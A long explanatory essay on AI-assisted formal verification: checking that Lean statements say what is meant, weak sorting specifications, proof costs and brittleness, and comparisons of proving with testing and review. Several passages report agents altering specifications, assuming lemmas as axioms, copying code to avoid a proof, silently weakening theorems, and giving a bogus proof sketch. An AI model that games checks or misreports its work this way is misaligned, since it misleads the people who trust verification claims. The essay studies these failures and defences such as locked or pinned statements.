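`lake check` can't replace `comparator` because it doesn't compare the theorem with a trusted statement. It also lists the axioms used by everything it exports, including Lean's basic library, so when Artificial Wasteland ran it on a theorem that uses no axioms, it still listed Lean's three standard axioms.

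*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes these checks on a very large proof. An AI-written proof of the hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, came out in November 2026. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules, confirmed that the main theorems use only the standard axioms, and replayed each module through Lean's kernel. Two other checkers also accepted the exported proof, Nanoda in 28 minutes on 80 threads and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64.

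Some kernels produced no verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one type it uses, but a newer con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean hit its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised it. The official comparator was still running when he last updated the page that day, but con-leche's own version of the comparison had already matched all five main theorems. A careful record has to distinguish "declined" and "still running" from "rejected".

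Size is becoming a problem. The exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels won't scale that far.

The sorting theorem would pass every one of these kernels, and it should, because it is true.

### Is it the right theorem?

The technical checks mostly guard against AI agents exploiting bugs in the proof software, which is rarer than text that claims more than the theorem proves. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but the site had to correct thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove. Models reviewed the text, so thirteen is only a rough count.

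Reading the theorem's statement is the most important check. The reader starts from the theorem and follows each name to its definition until the only definitions left are in a library that others have reviewed. Lean's manual recommends particular care with custom notation and type classes, which can change the meaning of a familiar symbol. Three of Sonny's files passed every kernel because of misleading definitions, which were found only by reading the files. The statement of the Riemann proof's main theorem is easier to trust because it uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

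In the sorting theorem, `xs` appears only as the input to `sort`, so the statement doesn't relate the items in the output to those in the input. None of the definitions is misleading. Someone with the ten hours of classes that Taylor found sufficient could probably spot this omission in one line, but it would be much harder to spot in a specification of several thousand lines.

A reader can back up this judgement with small proofs. One shows that the theorem's assumptions can be met, by giving an input that satisfies them all. This exposes a vacuous proof, such as the one that assumed 3^x = 5 for a natural number x, but it won't expose an assumption that is too strong. A sorting theorem restricted to lists with at most one item would pass, because such lists exist. It is therefore better to test with typical inputs. The theorem in the example has no assumptions, so it passes with any input.

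Another check is to have a model try to prove the negation of the formal statement. If it succeeds, the statement is false, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros. This check also misses the sorting fault, because that theorem is true but too weak.

A better test for a weak specification is whether it allows two different answers. For sorting numbers, there should be only one. If S(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for the input x, a model can try to prove

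$$S(x, y) \wedge S(x, z) \;\Rightarrow\; y = z$$

The weak specification allows more than one output per input, since both [] and [1] are acceptable for any input. A correct specification of sorting allows only one, but checking for a single acceptable output is no use for tasks with several right answers, such as finding any route through a maze.

### Trying wrong answers on the specification

Running the function once on [3, 1, 2] would expose the fault. But ordinary tests check only the code, not the theorem. If the model had written a correct sorting function with the same weak theorem, every test would pass. Somebody who later changed the code and relied on the proof to catch mistakes could then miss them.

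Xie and colleagues test the specification directly. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on pairs of inputs and outputs. The postcondition should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. To make wrong outputs, they first asked a model for five plausible but faulty versions of each program, then used a tool that makes small changes to the code, and finally altered the correct outputs themselves. They aimed for ten wrong outputs for every correct one.

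The choice of wrong outputs matters. For the input [2, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 2]. Moving its items around gives [2, 1, 2] or [2, 2, 1], and the weak specification rejects both, so it looks fine. Dropping an item gives [1, 2], which it accepts. It is surprisingly easy to write a specification of sorting that still has a gap:

| What the specification requires | A wrong output it accepts for [2, 1, 2] |
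| --- | --- |
| The output is in order | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every item in it also comes from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every number in the input also appears in it | [1, 1, 2] |
| It is in order and has each number as often as the input does | None |

Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, or about 6% of the benchmark's problems, after human experts had reviewed the specifications. One problem was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

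The tool could convert 85% of the postconditions. It can't run postconditions about infinitely many values, so people reviewed those by hand. Vempaty and colleagues point out that it also misses any requirement the test cases don't exercise. Their own check, which requires a postcondition to mention the separate specification, takes less work but wouldn't catch the sorting fault either.

A related check is to put a bug into the code and see whether the proof fails, as Google DeepMind's team did for Signal. For example, merge sort sorts two halves of a list and then merges them. If someone deletes the step that keeps the leftover items when one half runs out, the function loses data but its output is still in order. The weak theorem, which covers only the order of the output, would still hold. A theorem using the full specification would be false, because that specification also requires the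 output to contain every item in the input.

When code changes, Dafny tries to verify it again, but in Lean the old proof script may break only because the code looks different, even if the theorem is still true. A broken script is therefore little evidence that the theorem is false until someone has tried to repair the script or has found an input that makes the theorem false.

### Keeping the statement away from the prover

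These checks are useless if the model can edit the statement afterwards, so the important statements belong in a small separate file that people review and the model can't change. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a benchmark that works this way. People write each trusted statement once, and a problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the submission.

A locked statement wouldn't help the company in the sorting example, which wrote the weak specification itself.

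If mathematicians want to rely on a paper's argument, somebody also has to compare its intermediate statements with those in the Lean code, or the authors have to say that the code supports only the theorem. This is necessary because of mismatches like the one Bastounis and colleagues found with Navier–Stokes.

### What should a claim of verification include?

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". In his view the correct form is "formally verifying X properties of Y", with a list of what the authors trust, what they proved and what they didn't. This is a sensible rule, and it costs very little. If the company applied it to the sorting function, the claim would read something like this:

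| Part of the claim | For the sorting function |
| --- | --- |
| Property | The output is in ascending order. There is no proof that it contains the input's items. |
| Object | The Lean function `sort`, in a named version of the file and of Lean. The proof does not cover the compiled program. |
| Assumptions | None about the input list. |
| Trusted base | Lean's logic, the kernels that checked the proof, and the definitions in the theorem. Anyone who runs the function also trusts Lean's compiler and runtime. |
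| Review | The name of the person who compared the statement with what the company wanted, and the date. |

The first row gives the fault away to a reader who knows no Lean.

Other people should also be able to repeat the checks. Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint of each file, the logs and the commands to run. For systems that produce many verified programs, Vempaty and colleagues recommend publishing the share that the verifier accepts and at least one of two other figures, preferably both: how many postconditions refer to a specification, and how many specifications pass a test like Post2Exe.

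The reviewer's name is the detail most likely to be missing from a verification claim. Keles writes that when a few specialists did all the verification, readers assumed they had not proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on it and other researchers reviewed and built on their work. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. Nobody has reviewed most of it that way, so when a claim names no reviewer, readers have little reason to think anyone has read the statement.

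## What do the proofs cost to produce and maintain?

*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment in building a tiny SAT solver with a coding agent. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Arnaud Spiwack, whose doctorate was on proofs of programs, wrote the specifications and a few types in Rocq, and the agent wrote almost all the code and all the proofs.

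The solver's specification is simple. If it answers yes, some choice of values must make the formula true, and if it answers no, none can. Proving that the solver meets this specification required an invariant of about 50 lines. A typical solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and takes the guess back if it reaches a contradiction. If the formula requires "x or y" and the solver guesses that x is false, y must be true. The invariant has to record that y depends on that guess, because otherwise the solver could take back the guess and wrongly keep y. Spiwack at first forgot parts of the invariant, and each time the agent spent a long while proving the incomplete version, or failing to, before he corrected it and they tried again.

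One proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines. Spiwack usually used up his weekly token allowance in under two days, and once by the middle of the first afternoon. Nearly all of the tokens seemed to go to proofs. He had no exact figures, but he guesses that the proofs took on the order of a hundred times as many tokens to generate as the code. When he tried a cheaper model, the results were "disastrous".

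He also had to watch the agent, which altered his specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms, and made the algorithm worse when that simplified a proof. Once it copied the whole program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct. The specifications covered the solver's answers but not how it found them, so he had to read the code carefully too.

Spiwack found this considerably faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without a proof. He notes that this was one small project. Still, most companies face the second comparison, because they would otherwise use unverified software.

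Lean's slides from June quote a very different experience from Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Published standards already define what most cryptographic functions must compute, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tokens and lines of proof

In the project by Anthropic and Theorem, which proved that programs never crash, a single proof could take more than 100 million tokens. The proofs are also extremely long for the amount of code. One of the programs uses cJSON, a small C library for the data format JSON:

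| Code | Who wrote the proof | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert | People | 5,900 | 32,000 | 5 |
| seL4 | People | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| cJSON | Claude | 391 | 630,000 | 1,600 |

Such ratios depend on what is counted. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's ratio at 8. The cJSON figure is especially hard to compare because the theorem is about a compiled program, which also contains start-up code and parts of the standard C library, so Claude's proof must cover much more than 391 lines. It also proves a weaker property than seL4's proof does.

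The length of a proof says less about the effort behind it when a model wrote it. A person needs many years to write 630,000 lines, while a model can produce them in days, and there is little pressure to keep them short. Somebody still has to store and recheck them, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof.

A single subscription can be enough to produce a large proof if the user is willing to wait. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using Claude to formalise a new theorem in financial mathematics in Isabelle. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its token limit, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from Fable's notes and plans. The finished proof took three weeks of nearly non-stop work on one subscription and is more than 100,000 lines long.

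Ordinary automation can also reduce token use. Dafny's developers proposed a tool in which a language model adds only the annotations the solver needs, and the solver does the rest. Spiwack likewise thinks agents work best when they have many specialised tools to call, because a general model is slow and expensive for routine steps.

### Why a small change breaks a proof

A proof can break even when the program still does exactly the same thing. Here is the absolute-value function again, this time in Lean, with a proof that its result is never negative:

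```
def absVal (n : Int) : Int := if n < 0 then -n else n

theorem absVal_nonneg (n : Int) : 0 ≤ absVal n := by
  unfold absVal
  by_cases h : n < 0
  · rw [if_pos h]; omega
  · rw [if_neg h]; omega
```

The proof treats negative and non-negative numbers separately. In the negative case, `rw [if_pos h]` replaces an expression that begins `if n < 0` with `-n`, and then `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finishes the case. If a programmer later reverses the condition and writes `if 0 ≤ n then n else -n`, the function still gives the same results and the theorem is still true, but the proof fails because the expression that `rw` needs is no longer there. Replacing the last three lines with `split <;> omega` would have avoided this, because `split` works with whatever condition the `if` contains.

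*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether Lean proofs survive harmless changes like this one. The proofs its researchers inspected depended on details of the code in several ways, so different changes broke different proofs. Some required a particular expression to be present, as `rw` does above. Others relied on Lean confirming by computation that two expressions are equal, or on the form in which a tactic leaves a simplified expression.

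Changing a data type breaks more proofs. Suppose a compiler handles expressions made of numbers, sums and products, and the proofs of 40 lemmas about these expressions use induction, with one case for each kind. If someone adds subtraction, all 40 proofs lack a case. Some lemmas may also need a new statement, which can break every proof that uses them.

Agents are good at much of this work. Spiwack was most impressed that his agent would trace an error to a lemma missing from another file and add it there. Traditional automation reports the error, and the user has to find the right place to fix it. A larger example, from Lean's slides, is Ilya Sergey's 39,000-line formalisation of the borrow checker for Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. Claude repaired proofs and did routine cases, but a person still had to come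 up with new proof strategies.

### Two garbage collectors

Sometimes fixing the proof script isn't enough because a change has made the old invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a case in a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs.

The garbage collector CertiGC keeps new objects apart from old ones and collects the new ones more often. If objects never change after the program creates them, an old object can't point to a newer one, because the newer one didn't exist yet. The collector can then ignore the old objects when it checks which new ones are still in use. Ignoring them is no longer safe once a program can overwrite an object's fields. The new version therefore keeps a list, called a remembered set, of places where an old object may point to a new one.

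OpenAI's Codex helped replace the false assumption and repair the proofs that relied on it. The final theorem stayed the same. It guarantees, roughly, that the objects a program can reach have the same connections before and after garbage collection.

A new version of the proof tool can also break proofs. F*, a programming language for verified software, relies on the solver Z3, as Dafny does. If an update changes the formulas that F* sends to Z3, Z3 may time out on a condition it used to prove, even though the program and the theorem haven't changed.

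Spiwack cites F* developer Nikhil Swamy's account of using agents to port an entire verified garbage collector from one version of F* to another. He says the port still took a lot of labour, but considerably less than doing it by hand. FStarLang's *Verified OCaml Garbage Collector* appears to be the result. It has about 24,000 lines in 46 modules and follows the current version of F*. The modules now have separate interfaces, so the tool can recheck only the affected parts after a change.

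Its main theorem is that a collection keeps every object the program can still reach and frees the rest, if memory was in a valid state beforehand. That proof is complete, but the memory allocator, which the team added, relies on three lemmas that F* accepts without proof. The documentation also lists properties that nobody has yet proved will still hold after an allocation. A port can therefore build and run before all of its proofs are finished.

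### Repairs that change the theorem

An agent can also make a broken proof pass by changing what it proves. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that Claude Code sometimes weakened statements without mentioning it. Claude Code could also be slow to repair proofs and repeat itself without making progress.

*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) uses the term "theory drift" for small changes that add up over many repairs. Its example began as nine files of definitions and theorem statements about a two-tank system, with the hard proofs left open for ChatGPT to help with. When the developer later compared the files with the original outline, definitions, assumptions and the main claims had all changed, although Isabelle had checked everything correctly. Each edit can look reasonable alone.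 For example, one repair might change "the level never exceeds the limit" to "the level never exceeds the limit while the pump is off", and a later repair might build on the weaker version.

*CAPRI* (2026) calls a repair a "false success" if the project builds but the model has changed something it wasn't authorised to change. It addresses this with a written contract that lists the text a repair must leave alone and the proof it may change. Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks the edit against the contract.

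A locked statement is harder to manage in software that keeps changing, because some statements have to change with it. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores each reviewer's decision with a digital fingerprint of the Lean statement and the definitions it uses. Reformatting a file leaves the decision valid, but if someone changes the definition of "sorted", the tool flags every theorem that depends on it for another look. A reviewer can also pin a statement, which blocks any change to it.

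In 344 runs with an agent, no change to a pinned statement got through. If the runs were independent, the largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{344} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.9\%$$

That is a good result, although an agent trying to defeat the tool might do better. Spiwack, who found it very hard to spot altered statements among the updated proofs, also recommends keeping the important statements separate.

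### When nobody understands the proof

Spiwack came to understand most of his solver's code because he had to write specifications for it and respond when proofs failed, but he lost track of the proofs. When one took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or had organised the proof badly. Rocq users normally write small tactics for recurring cases, but he didn't know which cases recurred.

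He argues that people who work by hand feel the "pain" of a bad design and fix it, whereas when an agent does the work, the design still causes problems but "the pain is missing". The repetition in Claude's Fermat proof suggests that this also happens on a much larger scale.

None of this makes a theorem less true. Traytel calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics, but the paper he had Claude formalise was written by people who understand its argument, and a finished theorem doesn't need new features. Software does, and when new features break its proofs, a team that can't follow them depends on a model to repair them.

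That may be acceptable. Programmers seldom read the machine code that a compiler produces, because they can regenerate it from the source. A team could treat proofs the same way, discarding a bad one and paying a model for another. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler is reliable, while an agent may use up a week's tokens and fail. Somebody then has to work out whether the code, the invariant or the agent is at fault. Agents can help with this too. When Spiwack's agent reported that something couldn't be proved, it produced counterexamples, and he found its explanations good.

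### How much expert time is left?

Agents have greatly reduced the time experts spend writing proofs, though the size of the saving is uncertain. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report that three experts using agents finished a set of F* projects in two weeks, and estimate that the proofs would have taken roughly half a year by hand. The experts spent six person-weeks, so the time fell by a factor of about four if "half a year" means one person's time, or about thirteen if it means all three people's.

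Theorem Labs gives a much larger estimate of the time saved in its translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean. It estimates that the work would have taken two and three-quarter person-years by hand, whereas with models it took two person-days of manual proving, not counting the work of building the system. In both cases, the people who ran the project also estimated how long it would have taken without AI.

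Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had spent several months proving one stage of a compiler correct. Claude Code proved a closely related stage in about 96 hours under her guidance. This comparison also gives the agent an advantage, because it had the earlier proof as a template, while she and her colleague had to work out the method.

Ioannidis and colleagues still had to describe each task, review the specifications the agents wrote, and sometimes supply a key invariant. The speaker in Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026) used agents to write and verify all 121 algorithm variants from a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and says the bottleneck is now reviewing the code and proofs. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* likewise warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and advises choosing a system's abstractions with human readers in mind.

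Reviewers can save time by skipping the proofs, but making proofs easier to produce won't make it easier to decide what a program should do. Tolmach and Klaus also see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. Spiwack thinks a project now needs both a programmer and someone who can write specifications, though he points out that his company sells that expertise.

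## Does proving find bugs that testing misses?

An unfinished proof attempt can be worth the effort if it exposes a bug, but it is harder to say whether testing would have found the same bug with less work.

A test runs a program P on some input x and checks the result against a requirement S. If A(x) stands for the assumptions about the input, then a failed test and a proof establish these two statements:

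$$\text{Failed test: } \exists x\; \big(A(x) \wedge \neg S(x, P(x))\big) \qquad \text{Proof: } \forall x\; \big(A(x) \Rightarrow S(x, P(x))\big)$$

The theorem that a program meets its specification on every input is the negation of the claim that it fails on some input. A single failed test therefore refutes the theorem, and a proof means that no such test can fail. A passed test doesn't establish either statement.

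### What a stuck proof can reveal

In 2025, Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, found a bug through a proof before anyone had written the code. Monad settles the order of transactions before executing them, so it accepts a transaction based on the sender's balance three blocks earlier. To ensure the sender can still pay the fee, the design reserves 10 MON (Monad's currency) in each account. With some exceptions, execution cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something else. The theorem was that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it is executed. If a sender couldn't, the chain would halt.

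The first design checked only the sender's balance. But an account's owner can let a program control it, and other people's transactions can call that program. Suppose Alice has 12 MON and Bob's transaction makes her program send all of it elsewhere. Bob's balance is fine, so the check passes. If Alice's own transaction comes next, she can't pay its fee.

A proof has to show that every account keeps its reserve. The check ensures this for the sender, but nothing in the design ensures it for anyone else, so the proof gets stuck on showing, in effect, that Alice still has her reserve. Someone who asks why this is hard to prove will soon think of Bob. The fix was to check every changed account that doesn't belong to a smart contract.

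A stuck proof doesn't always mean there is a bug. For example, an attempt to prove k + 0 = k without induction gets stuck even though the theorem is true. Keles points out in a December 2025 essay that a counterexample makes a theorem false, while the lack of a proof does not. Rocq users therefore also have QuickChick, a tool that tests a theorem on random inputs before anyone spends time proving it.

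Category Labs reports that Codex and Claude may spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Its engineers now write the theorem, ask the models for counterexamples, fix the design, ask again, and only then ask for a proof.

### Bugs that testing left behind

One experiment compared proof with random testing on an interpreter written in Rust that contained seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five and the proof missed none. The sample is small, and the result depends on how good the random tester was.

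A bug in Rust's library for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) shows how much the tester matters. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". In the text "zabb", the library returned "b" instead of the whole text. A programmer had argued against random testing because a generic fuzzer had missed this bug. In reply, *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a small fuzzer that matklad wrote for regular expressions, which found a different bug and then this one. matklad admits this is weak evidence, since the fuzzer's author knew what to look for.

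The project by Anthropic and Theorem is better evidence, because the proofs and the existing fuzz tests checked the same property of the same code. The proof work still found hundreds of bugs. One occurred only on an unusual input of about 20 MB. Fuzzing usually favours short inputs because more of them can be run, while the theorems covered all inputs below 64 MB. But the money spent on tokens for the proofs would also have paid for much more fuzzing.

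Some projects combine testing and proving. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Andrews and Zhang credit the proofs, which force the agent to state what happens in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary that is being searched. An agent that read and tested the code this closely would probably have found some of the bugs without proving anything.

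### Proof compared with review

Category Labs also tested whether models could find its bugs by reading the design or the code. One bug was in a plan to let users change the size of their reserve. If a user raised it in block n, then between blocks n + 3 and n + 6 Monad could accept a transaction whose fee the user couldn't pay. The models did as follows:

| Model | Asked only to review the design | With a Rocq proof |
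| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tried | Found it when asked for a counterexample |
| GPT-5.4 | Found it | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed it | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed it and reported false bugs | Found it by reading an old proof of another design |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Found it | Not tried |

Rocq helped two of the models, but newer versions of GPT and Claude found the bug by review alone. Earlier discussions of the bug may have been in their training data, and Category Labs says the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

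Opus 4.8 did miss other bugs, including one in the C++ code that checks the reserve, where repeated reviews found nothing. The engineers then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, and it produced a bogus one. When they asked for a counterexample to the same specification, it found the bug. The formal specification was enough to find the bug without a completed proof.

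That bug also counts in favour of running the software, because it crashed a node on Monad's test network and the earlier proof had covered only a model of the design. The bug appeared only under particular timings, so the other nodes kept running.

The engineers found another bug by proving properties of the C++ code itself, and ordinary testing is much less likely to expose this one. The program stored two 32-byte arrays side by side and read both through a pointer to the first. The arrays are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard forbids reading past the end of one into the next, and a compiler may assume that this never happens. In a small demonstration, a program writes 123 into the second array, then overwrites it with 0 in a loop that runs one step too far. After GCC optimised the program, it still returned 123. Tests pass until a compiler optimises code based on that assumption,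 while a proof based on the standard fails immediately. Opus 4.8 missed this bug even when told to look for violations of the standard.

Boris Cherny's run, in which Opus 5.5 formalised the Claude Agent SDK, is harder to interpret. Some of the 16 fixes were for race conditions, faults that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus think the method works because formalising code forces people and models to reason explicitly about its behaviour and assumptions. That is plausible, but measuring Lean's contribution would require a second run in which the same model reviewed the same code without Lean.

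### Four ways to find a logic bug

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule for how a program should behave, often without causing a crash that a fuzzer would detect. The study tested four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports how well several methods found 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite, two compression libraries and an image library. Each method had three tries per bug with Claude Mythos 5. When the researchers told the model which rule the code broke, it found all 21 bugs by informal proof and 20 by code review. Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to find inputs that send the program down a given path, found 13. Fuzzing with checks written by the model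 found 1. Without being told the rule, the model found 11 by code review and 8 by informal proof.

None of the study's four methods was machine-checked proof in a tool such as Lean or Rocq, so the study can't show whether such proofs find more or fewer bugs than review does. The model wrote informal "proofs", with no kernel to check them, and looked for bugs where the argument failed. Symbolic execution is the closest of the four to formal methods, and many people would count it as one.

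Knowing which rule was broken raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21, a much bigger difference than the one between proof and review. This fits Category Labs' experience with formal specifications. The fuzzing score probably understates how well fuzzing works in general, because projects like SQLite are tested so heavily that most of their remaining bugs are hard to find by testing. The set of bugs is also small, and newer models have memorized some of them.

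Informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred new faults in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs, called eBPF programs, are safe to run. One fault came from the rule that a valid pointer is never zero. The kernel applied this rule to comparisons that check only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit address. Those bits can all be zero when the address isn't, as with 2³², so the kernel allowed a dangerous memory read.

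Someone looking for bugs doesn't need a proof-checking kernel, because a counterexample is easy to check. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude, when asked to prove that Rust's safety rules work, found a five-line program that follows the rules and still reads freed memory, and that the tool Miri confirms the fault. Even so, Nicholas Carlini, who isn't a Rust expert, asked Rust developers to check it before he filed a report. If Claude had instead produced an informal proof that the rules were safe, people would have had to check the whole argument.

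### Keles's case for using both

Keles, who works on software testing, argues in a December 2025 essay for using testing alongside proof. He accepts that only a proof can show that bugs are absent. As evidence, he cites the random testing that found no bugs in CompCert's verified passes and only 2 in the rest of CompCert, compared with 79 in GCC and 202 in Clang, two ordinary C compilers.

But some questions are easier to answer by measuring than by proving. A program's speed depends on the processor's caches and on how well it predicts which branch the program will take, and few people could write a useful mathematical model of that for every machine. A benchmark measures the speed by running the program on the actual machine.

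Verified code can also be too slow to use. Rocq's basic natural numbers are chains, in which 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of 0, so adding a million to a million takes about a million steps. Keles recommends writing two versions of a program, a simple one that is proved correct and a fast one for real use, and comparing their outputs on many generated inputs, which is called differential fuzzing. He says this "lifts the proof to the production implementation". That is too strong, because users of the fast version still depend on testing.

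Models have also improved testing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a function's documentation, works out a property that should always hold, and tests it on generated inputs. The agent tested whether NumPy's function for drawing from the Wald distribution returns only positive numbers, as it should, and found negative ones. It wrote 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Of the 50 reports that the team selected and reviewed, 56% were valid, and 32% were both valid and worth reporting.

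A tester can choose the wrong property as easily as a prover can. For example, one bug report said that a function for calculating the date of Easter didn't always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also handles an older calendar.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* comes closest to a comparison by cost. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for the Zstandard compression format from its published standard. Luu tried 26 versions of the instructions, which named methods such as fuzzing, Lean or Verus, and ran each version 80 times at each effort level. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and property-based tests did slightly better on average than formal methods. Giving no instructions about checking did better than most of the instructions Luu tried. The agents used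 nearly every method badly, and with formal methods they mostly proved irrelevant properties.

The results changed with a newer model. Luu reports in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that almost every run solved the Zstandard task, for about $1. On a harder task, rebuilding the document converter Pandoc, many methods beat the plain instructions, and the theorem prover ACL2 did well. These runs cost about $90,000, but 25 runs per method were too few for Luu to tell which methods were really better. Luu would want at least 100 times as many, which would cost about $9 million at the same price.

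Both experiments measure whether agents write correct programs, so they don't show which method finds more bugs in existing code. Review and testing are the sensible place to start looking for those bugs, because they take little effort and someone can confirm a bug by running the program. Cherny's Claude Code team has Claude write and review about 90% of its code. The team's agents check their work with end-to-end, property and differential tests, according to Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026).

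Writing down a formal property and asking a model to break it takes a little more effort, and it found Monad bugs that review had missed. A full proof is worth the effort when one missed bug could be disastrous, as on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse a theft. It is also worthwhile when the fault depends on rare timing or on an input nobody would think to try. For other software, many of the extra bugs may hardly matter. After filing more than 500 reports in a month, Keles (2026) wondered in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* whether bugs that billions of people had never hit were important. But attackers look for such bugs, so their importance depends on what the software protects.

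A fair comparison would give each method the same programs, the same model and the same budget, including the experts' time, and count confirmed bugs by severity. It should also record which bugs both methods found. Category Labs passes on a suggestion to estimate the total number of bugs the way biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond, by marking one catch and counting the marked frogs in the next. If testing found 40 bugs and proving found 30, with 12 in common, the estimate would be

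$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together, the two methods would have found 58 different bugs and missed about 42. The formula assumes that a bug found by one method is no more likely than any other bug to be found by the second. If both methods tend to find the easy bugs, their findings will overlap more, and the true total will be higher than the estimate of 100.

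## Why are some software engineers sceptical?

Engineers doubted program verification long before language models existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that it was "bound to fail", and sceptics still use many of their arguments.

The sceptics' case starts with mathematics, where, they say, a proof convinces people only after others have discussed it, restated it in their own terms and used the result. The written proof alone is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the fatal flaw for eleven years. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's.

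Program proofs are too long and dull for anyone to give them that kind of attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They didn't believe anyone could build such a machine, but they expected that if someone did, programmers would trust it blindly and remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected programmers to verify every Euclid program.

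The technical part of De Millo and colleagues' argument is out of date. The imaginary verifier wrote 67 lines of proof per line of code. Claude's proof about cJSON has about 1,600, but a proof assistant's kernel checks them, so nobody has to read them. De Millo and colleagues could also point out that nobody had yet verified a working system, but seL4 and CompCert have since been verified.

De Millo and Lipton also had an interest in the matter, since they had worked on mutation testing, a rival way to gain confidence in software that makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Forty years later, Lipton (2019) wrote in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a Harvard professor was including their paper in a collection of 46 classics and had passed on a colleague's complaint about the paper's "polemical overreach".

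Ivan Gavran revisited the paper's arguments in August 2026. He thinks AI has weakened the claim that automatic verification is out of reach, according to Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), which summarises his essay. His example is Igor Konnov's work in Lean on the safety of the Ben-Or protocol, which lets computers reach agreement even when some fail. He accepts that no proof covers the step from what people want to a formal specification, and that reliable engineering also needs peer review, layered defences and economic trade-offs.

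Gavran is too quick to dismiss one of the 1979 arguments. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth something only if people derived the program and the specification independently. If a programmer keeps adjusting each to fit the other, their agreement means little. Gavran answers that when the two conflict, people decide which to change, which works if people do decide. When a model writes both, as in Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, the objection is stronger than it was in 1979.

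### Why formal methods stayed rare

In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne (2019) writes that the usual explanations are that proofs cost too much and that a website doesn't need to be as reliable as an aeroplane. He finds these roughly true but not very informative, and says that even most people who build medical devices and aircraft don't use formal methods.

Wayne distinguishes verifying code from verifying a design, and full verification from partial. A partial proof about a login system might show that it never accepts a wrong password. A full proof would also have to show that it locks the account after three wrong attempts, if the specification requires that. People who argue about formal methods often don't address each other's points, because one side attacks full verification while the other defends partial verification.

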